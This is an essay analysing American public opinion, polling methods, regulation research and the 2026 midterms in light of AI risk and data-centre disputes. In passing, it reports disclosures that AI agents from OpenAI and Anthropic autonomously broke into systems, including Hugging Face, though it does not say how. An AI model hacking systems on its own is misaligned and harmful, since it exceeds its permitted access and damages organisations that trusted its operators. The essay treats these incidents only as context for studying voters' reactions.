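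The most relevant October question was about hacking. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many job losses and 33% for human extinction. Most Americans evidently don't dismiss the kind of ability that Anthropic claimed in April and both companies' models displayed in the summer. However, they may have thought the same in 2025, and some were probably thinking of criminals using AI, not models acting by themselves.

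The same poll shows why comparing results from different pollsters is risky. It made people choose whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad. Three weeks earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 39% saw a negative effect, but half of its respondents were unsure or didn't answer. The 18-point gap comes from this difference in the questions and could be mistaken for a surge in hostility to AI.

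### Did any change last?

Nobody seems to have published later results for the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society, so it isn't known whether the September rise, if it was real, lasted through the autumn. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a mid-November collection of recent surveys, cites no interviews newer than those conducted for ABC News from 9 to 13 October.

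Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and four of the five in his chart had finished before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Many of the polls taken after that relied on volunteers. Roser has good reason to be cautious about these. In his example, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in a volunteer poll that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. But a constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, because it affects earlier and later answers equally. A volunteer panel that repeats its questions can therefore be more useful for measuring change than an excellent survey that asks them once.

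### Jobs, data centres and the midterms

Other things were also changing Americans' minds about AI, including fear for jobs, which had been rising since well before July. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in May 2026. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% feared for a job in their own household, after a series of layoffs that included 17% of the staff at the software firm Intuit.

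Young adults fit this explanation especially well. In Gallup's survey, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. In June, Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people this age were looking for their first proper job, and the group had become more negative before the companies disclosed anything about break-ins.

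Data centres also cause discontent, because they raise electricity bills and annoy the people who live near them. In the ABC News poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them. Candidates from both parties were calling for a pause in construction before the midterm elections on 3 November. Some voters who told Reuters and Ipsos in September that AI was bad for society may have been thinking of a nearby data centre.

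The events also happened too close together for polls to separate their effects. Coxon resigned days before Amodei published his essay, and the Reuters/Ipsos interviews began within a week of the essay. A poll taken in mid-September measured the combined effect of all the news up to then, including anything politicians had said about it.

The most serious gap is that no poll series measures whether people believe the disclosures. A jump in concern in August could have meant that people believed OpenAI, or that they thought it was hiding something worse. If concern stayed the same, they might have disbelieved OpenAI, missed the story, or believed it without becoming more concerned.

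### What a better comparison would need

The simplest improvement is to interview the same people twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 39%, a pollster who draws a new sample each time needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.39 \times 0.61)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}100$$

people in each poll. If the same people answer both times and their answers correlate at 0.7, about 1,200 are enough, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out. Since nobody knows when the next disclosure will come, the pollster would have to run the survey every month or so and wait.

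It also needs a comparison to account for everything else in the news. Pollsters could ask about a risk that the disclosure didn't concern and subtract the change in those answers. In an invented example, the share who see a high risk of AI hacking rises from 65% to 73% after a disclosure, while the share who see a high risk of job losses rises from 62% to 65%. The estimated effect of the disclosure is then 8 − 3 = 5 points. The method assumes that both shares would otherwise have risen equally, and it will underestimate the effect if news of a break-in also makes people fear for their jobs.

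YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported on British opinion in the week of the September warnings. British newspapers covered the same events, but Britain had no midterm campaign, so a similar rise there would be hard to attribute to American politics.

Researchers could try a rougher version with existing data. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* draws on a survey of 5,154 people that ran from 5 July to 1 August. In the middle of that period, OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents. If interviews were spread evenly, comparing people who answered before 20 July with those who answered later could reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. People who respond promptly to surveys differ from those who need reminding, so the researchers would have to adjust for age, education and similar traits.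 The survey ended two days after Anthropic's disclosure, too soon to show much about its effect.

Finally, pollsters should ask whether people had heard of the disclosure, who they thought had reported it, and whether they believed it. The break-in at Hugging Face would also suit an experiment that varies the source, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all published accounts of it.

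## What credibility gaps do in politics

Even if everyone believed what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, people's political views might not change. Researchers have corrected people's factual beliefs on other subjects and found that their political attitudes hardly changed.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments spanning 11 years. Americans tend to overestimate how many people in the country are foreign-born, so the researchers gave randomly chosen respondents the true figure. Those respondents lowered their estimates, but their views on immigration barely changed. The researchers suggest that people may guess high because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way round. Beliefs about AI could work similarly. A man who calls Mythos Preview a marketing stunt because he dislikes Anthropic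 will probably dislike the company just as much after someone proves the model works.

*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports how people responded during the 2016 presidential campaign to journalists' corrections of claims that Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on their opinion of him. That isn't necessarily irrational, since a voter who supports a candidate for many reasons needn't drop him over one wrong statistic.

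Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) is more encouraging about persuasion. Coppock analysed many randomised experiments on policy questions and found that people's views usually moved a little in the direction the information favoured. The shifts were similar in size and direction for Republicans and Democrats, and for people who initially supported or opposed a policy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Some participants in Coppock's experiments read arguments for a policy, whereas people who read a corrected number have to work out its implications themselves. Small effects are also easy to miss, which may be why Menon and Zhang found no change in policy views. People may also be easier to persuade about AI than about immigration or Trump, because few have spent years defending an opinion about AI.

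### Endorsements that voters expect

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied whether voters discount a source whose opinion they could have guessed. During the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004, interviewers surveyed different people every day and asked which newspaper they read. Chiang and Knight used these surveys to compare readers who answered just before their newspaper endorsed a candidate with readers who answered afterwards.

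Readers were more likely to support a candidate after their newspaper endorsed that candidate, but the size of the effect depended on the paper's usual leaning. A left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat moved fewer readers than the same endorsement from a neutral or right-leaning paper. Likewise, a right-leaning paper's endorsement of a Republican moved fewer readers than one from a neutral or left-leaning paper. Chiang and Knight estimate that the most credible endorsements changed the votes of about 3% of a paper's readers, and the least credible changed less than 1%. Voters thus discounted predictable endorsements, roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

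Chiang and Knight's study is better evidence about real politics than a survey experiment, although they couldn't randomise who read which newspaper. But readers have many years to learn which way a newspaper leans, and AI companies have a much shorter political record. A company that asks for light regulation tells voters little, because most businesses would. If it asks for strict rules, voters may learn more, unless they think those rules would suit it.

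### Distrust and the demand for rules

People may want government to supervise companies because they don't believe what the companies publish. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found in *Regulation and Distrust* that countries where people trust each other less tend to have more regulation. In their model, people who expect business owners to cheat or pollute want the state to restrain them, even if they know officials are corrupt. Heavy regulation then discourages people from becoming more trusting, so distrust and regulation sustain each other.

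American views of AI fit this model fairly well. At least 41% of the voters in Veleonis' survey must have wanted more federal regulation while distrusting Congress to regulate AI responsibly. However, Aghion and colleagues studied trust in people generally, and someone who trusts other people can still distrust a company like OpenAI. The countries they compared also differed in many other ways.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk. Support was not significantly associated with political ideology, trust in government or trust in technology firms.

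Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis compared people who saw equal risk. Like the adjusted figures from Bullock and colleagues, it therefore leaves out any effect that distrust has by making people see more danger. Their result counts mainly against the idea that distrust increases support for regulation in a way that doesn't depend on perceived risk.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany,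 Britain and the United States preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms regulate themselves.

A preference of about 3 points is surprisingly small if people think companies can't police themselves. One explanation is that many people distrust their government nearly as much. Another is that the proposals were abstract. Respondents might have cared more about who was in charge if the proposals had named OpenAI or Google.

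### Rules that companies ask for

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, a problem that later writers call regulatory capture. Suppose a law required every developer of advanced AI to buy a licence for $50 million a year. A company the size of OpenAI could pay, but the fee would close most start-ups. If OpenAI supported the law, a voter who saw this would have reason to suspect it, even if the law would also make AI safer. Distrust can therefore make her want regulation in general but oppose the particular bill that companies accept.

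*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, compares AI companies' economic plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not yet begun. OpenAI had suggested a 32-hour working week without a loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic had floated taxes on computing power. The essay predicts that the people affected will either ask for more or reject the offer as illegitimate, citing the New Deal and the British welfare state, which followed years of organised pressure from below. Nobody has tested this prediction on voters, who might accept a generous offer from a company they distrust if it were written into law.

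Some campaigners already suspect capture. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes an event where Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, summed up the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." Penniman is a critic parodying the industry, but its election spending gives his parody some support. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025. Its backers included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and its affiliated groups supported candidates in both parties.

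Some of the industry's money supported regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a rival network called Public First (not the polling firm) supports stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic. The two networks fought each other in several primaries. A voter who treats any AI company's support as a bad sign would therefore have reason to suspect both sides. She could compare what each company would gain from the rules it wants, but few voters have time to do that.

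No experiment found so far has randomly assigned people to be told that an AI company supports a bill. This information could raise or lower support for the bill. Some people may think a company would accept strict rules on itself only if the danger were real, while others may conclude that the company wrote the rules.

### Following a party

People who can't check an AI company's claim, and don't trust the company, may rely on politicians they like. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, tested how far Republicans follow Trump, who had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They told some respondents that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to adopt the position attributed to him, whether it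 was liberal or conservative.

Trump has generally encouraged the AI industry. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* describes his White House as favouring light regulation and self-regulation by companies. Before the November election, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, he said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on new data centres. But Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Republican voters can therefore find prominent figures on their own side who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

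Party differences depend on the question. YouGov found that liberals have become much more worried since 2023 that AI will end humanity, while conservatives have not. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that both parties' voters support regulation when pollsters ask about it in general, but that Democrats want government to do more on specific economic questions. Neither pattern proves that people are following their leaders. Democrats were more willing to regulate business long before ChatGPT, so they may have reached their own conclusions about AI.

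Republicans have been less willing to follow Trump on data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults by the researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities. If the sample included about 300 Republicans, the margin of error for their figure is nearly 6 points, so the survey alone can't show that most Republicans were opposed. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans in its exit polls also opposed having a new data centre in their area, although they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

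Trump's view may count for less on data centres because people can see a building and read their own electricity bills. Few people can judge whether a model could break into a bank, so politicians have more room to shape their opinions. If so, disclosures like those in July could divide the parties more than data centres have. Researchers could test this by showing people the same reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, attributed to Trump, Bannon or Sanders.

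### Why AI had not divided voters by 2024

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why parties weren't fighting over AI despite widespread fear for jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people between 10 October and 4 November 2024, with 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

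The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of three political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons and chose their preferred policies. They could also choose to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, and received a link to sign it on Change.org at the end of the survey.

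In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed that share and the share who said they were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

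Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that making AI political reduces mobilisation is too broad. Hopeful or mixed messages made people slightly less inclined to act, which is hardly surprising, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. A politician who wanted to campaign against AI would therefore have little reason to be discouraged.

The gap between intending to sign a petition and signing one was much larger than any effect of the statements. Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That total is unrealistic because most Americans would never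 receive a link to a petition straight after answering a long series of questions about it.

The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. This resembles what happened when Mechanical Turk workers read experts' comments about AI, and it fits Coppock's finding that people don't simply cling to their existing views. Battiston and colleagues think this convergence helps explain why parties avoided the subject. A party that wants to stand out gains little from an issue on which most voters move towards the middle, and nobody yet knows which voters will gain or lose from AI.

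But the statements came from a fictional politician, so respondents had no party to follow, and many issues come to divide voters through party loyalty. The same statements might have divided respondents if the optimistic one had been attributed to Trump and the pessimistic one to Sanders. The statements were also about the economy, so the results don't show how voters would react to news that an AI model had attacked a company.

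The effects also did not seem to last. The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no significant difference in policy preferences between the groups. In the first survey, respondents who had read the pessimistic statement were 9.3 points more likely to want intervention than those who had read the optimistic one. A follow-up of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys and may have made people forget a short text about automation.

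Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues that came closer to a demonstration, showing workers videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh's figures about workers' own jobs did change views on redistribution, so personal relevance alone doesn't determine which policies people will support.

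### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

In the late 1990s, many Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food while Americans ate it without much argument. Distrust of the authorities is a common explanation. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Shipments of American GM soya began arriving in Europe later that year. *Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell and colleagues, 1999) found more trust in food regulators in the United States than in Europe.

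The scandal concerned beef, so if it turned people against GM food, it did so by damaging their trust in the people who vouched for both. An AI company could likewise lose public trust because of something social media companies did. Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the event Mills describes, thinks this has happened. He connects frustration with AI to long-standing distrust of technology companies, and thinks executives' own warnings have added to public anxiety.

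But later research weakened the explanation based on distrust. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three British surveys to test whether trust in regulators determined people's acceptance of GM food or merely reflected it. The results fitted the second account better. People who disliked the idea of GM food saw more risk and less benefit in it and trusted its regulators less, apparently all because of that general dislike. If attitudes to AI work like this, making a company's evidence more credible would do little to change them.

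Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and again just after it. Trust and acceptance both fell. But people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust after it, and trust was closely related to perceived risks and benefits in both surveys. An accident can thus lower opinion overall without changing which people are more worried than others.

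Governments reacted differently to Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of Germany's reactors in 2010, but within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close them all by 2022. Britain kept its plans for new reactors. People in both countries had seen the same disaster, so the event alone can't explain the difference. Germany had a large Green party with roots in the movement against nuclear power. About two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. They already had a policy when the accident happened, because they had been demanding the closure of the reactors for decades.

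Lundgren and Tallberg also compare AI with nuclear power, and expect opinion to change as people experience AI's effects themselves. The July break-ins were a weak trigger by this standard, because they harmed organisations most people had never heard of and voters had no familiar demand to rally behind. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and people clearly blame AI. The essay calls the threshold arbitrary, but the second condition is sensible, because workers who blame imports or interest rates for their job losses won't demand rules for AI.

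### AI in the 2026 midterms

People can support a policy without caring enough about it to change their vote. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. Conclusions about whether AI affected the result depend heavily on how pollsters measured its importance to voters.

| When | What voters answered | Result |
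|---|---|---|
| April | Most important issue, in their own words (Fox News) | At most 1% named AI |
| October | Most important issue in their vote for Congress (New York Times/Siena) | Less than 1% chose AI and data centres |
| After the election | What drove their vote (Cygnal, a Republican polling firm) | 1% for AI, the lowest of any option |
| Around election day | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 57% said yes in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi |

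The Fox News figure comes from *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Cygnal's from Mills, and the others from the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation.

These results are compatible. A voter who must name one issue will choose the cost of living if it matters slightly more to her than AI. If she can call several issues major, she is much more likely to include AI. AI may therefore have mattered to voters despite the low figures, but the high figures don't show that it changed many votes. The three low figures do suggest that the summer's disclosures and warnings failed to make AI many people's main concern, though people could have come to care much more about AI without ranking it first.

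If 1% of voters had decided on AI alone and had split 80 to 20 for one party instead of evenly, they would have added 0.6 percentage points to that party's lead, enough to decide only a very close race. To affect more seats, AI would have had to sway some of the many voters who called it a major factor but not the most important one.

The Talking Points Memo survey offers some evidence that it did. Of the people who opposed data centres in August, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's position on data centres. Adjusting for party doesn't rule this out, because independents can do the same.

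Other issues explain much of the Democrats' success. CBS News described the election as a referendum on Trump and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. These people may also have been more likely to oppose data centres, so a link between that opposition and voting for Democrats could partly reflect anger about prices.

Local ballot measures let people vote directly on data centres without choosing between parties. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* that voters approved 27 proposals to limit or oppose construction, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have favoured it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Persily noted that Democratic and Republican areas differed little in how they voted.

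That record is impressive, but the contests are not a national sample. By Bonatesta's count, 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, including four rezoning measures in Wilmington. Places where a data centre has already caused an argument are also more likely to hold a vote on one. Nine of the measures were non-binding, so voters could use them to complain without giving anything up.

The votes are an even poorer measure of whether people believe AI companies, because someone could accept every claim in a system card and still oppose a data centre nearby. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

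The industry's election spending is just as hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. These committees can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. One committee, Building the Future, put $4.8 million into Senator Darline Graham's campaign in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Alex Bores, a former New York legislator, told Miller and colleagues that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

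Bores had lost a primary in the spring after the industry spent heavily against him, so the candidates its money helped did not always lose. Republicans also lost widely in November, with or without support from AI companies. To find out whether the money hurt, researchers would need to compare the Republicans these companies supported with other Republicans in similar seats. Campaigners behaved as if it might hurt. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. Miller and colleagues found that the two main networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

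Voters also wanted the new Congress to act. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question assumed that some industry should face a crackdown, which probably raised the numbers, but respondents still had to choose AI over other industries.

A government can ignore a demand that few people vote on. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied company takeover rules in several countries and argued that business usually gets its way when voters aren't paying attention. Rules on who may test an AI model, and what its maker must publish, are at least as technical as takeover law. AI companies may therefore keep considerable influence over these rules even though most people distrust the companies. They have less control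 over decisions about data centres, because local opponents have a simple demand and, in some towns, can put it on the ballot.
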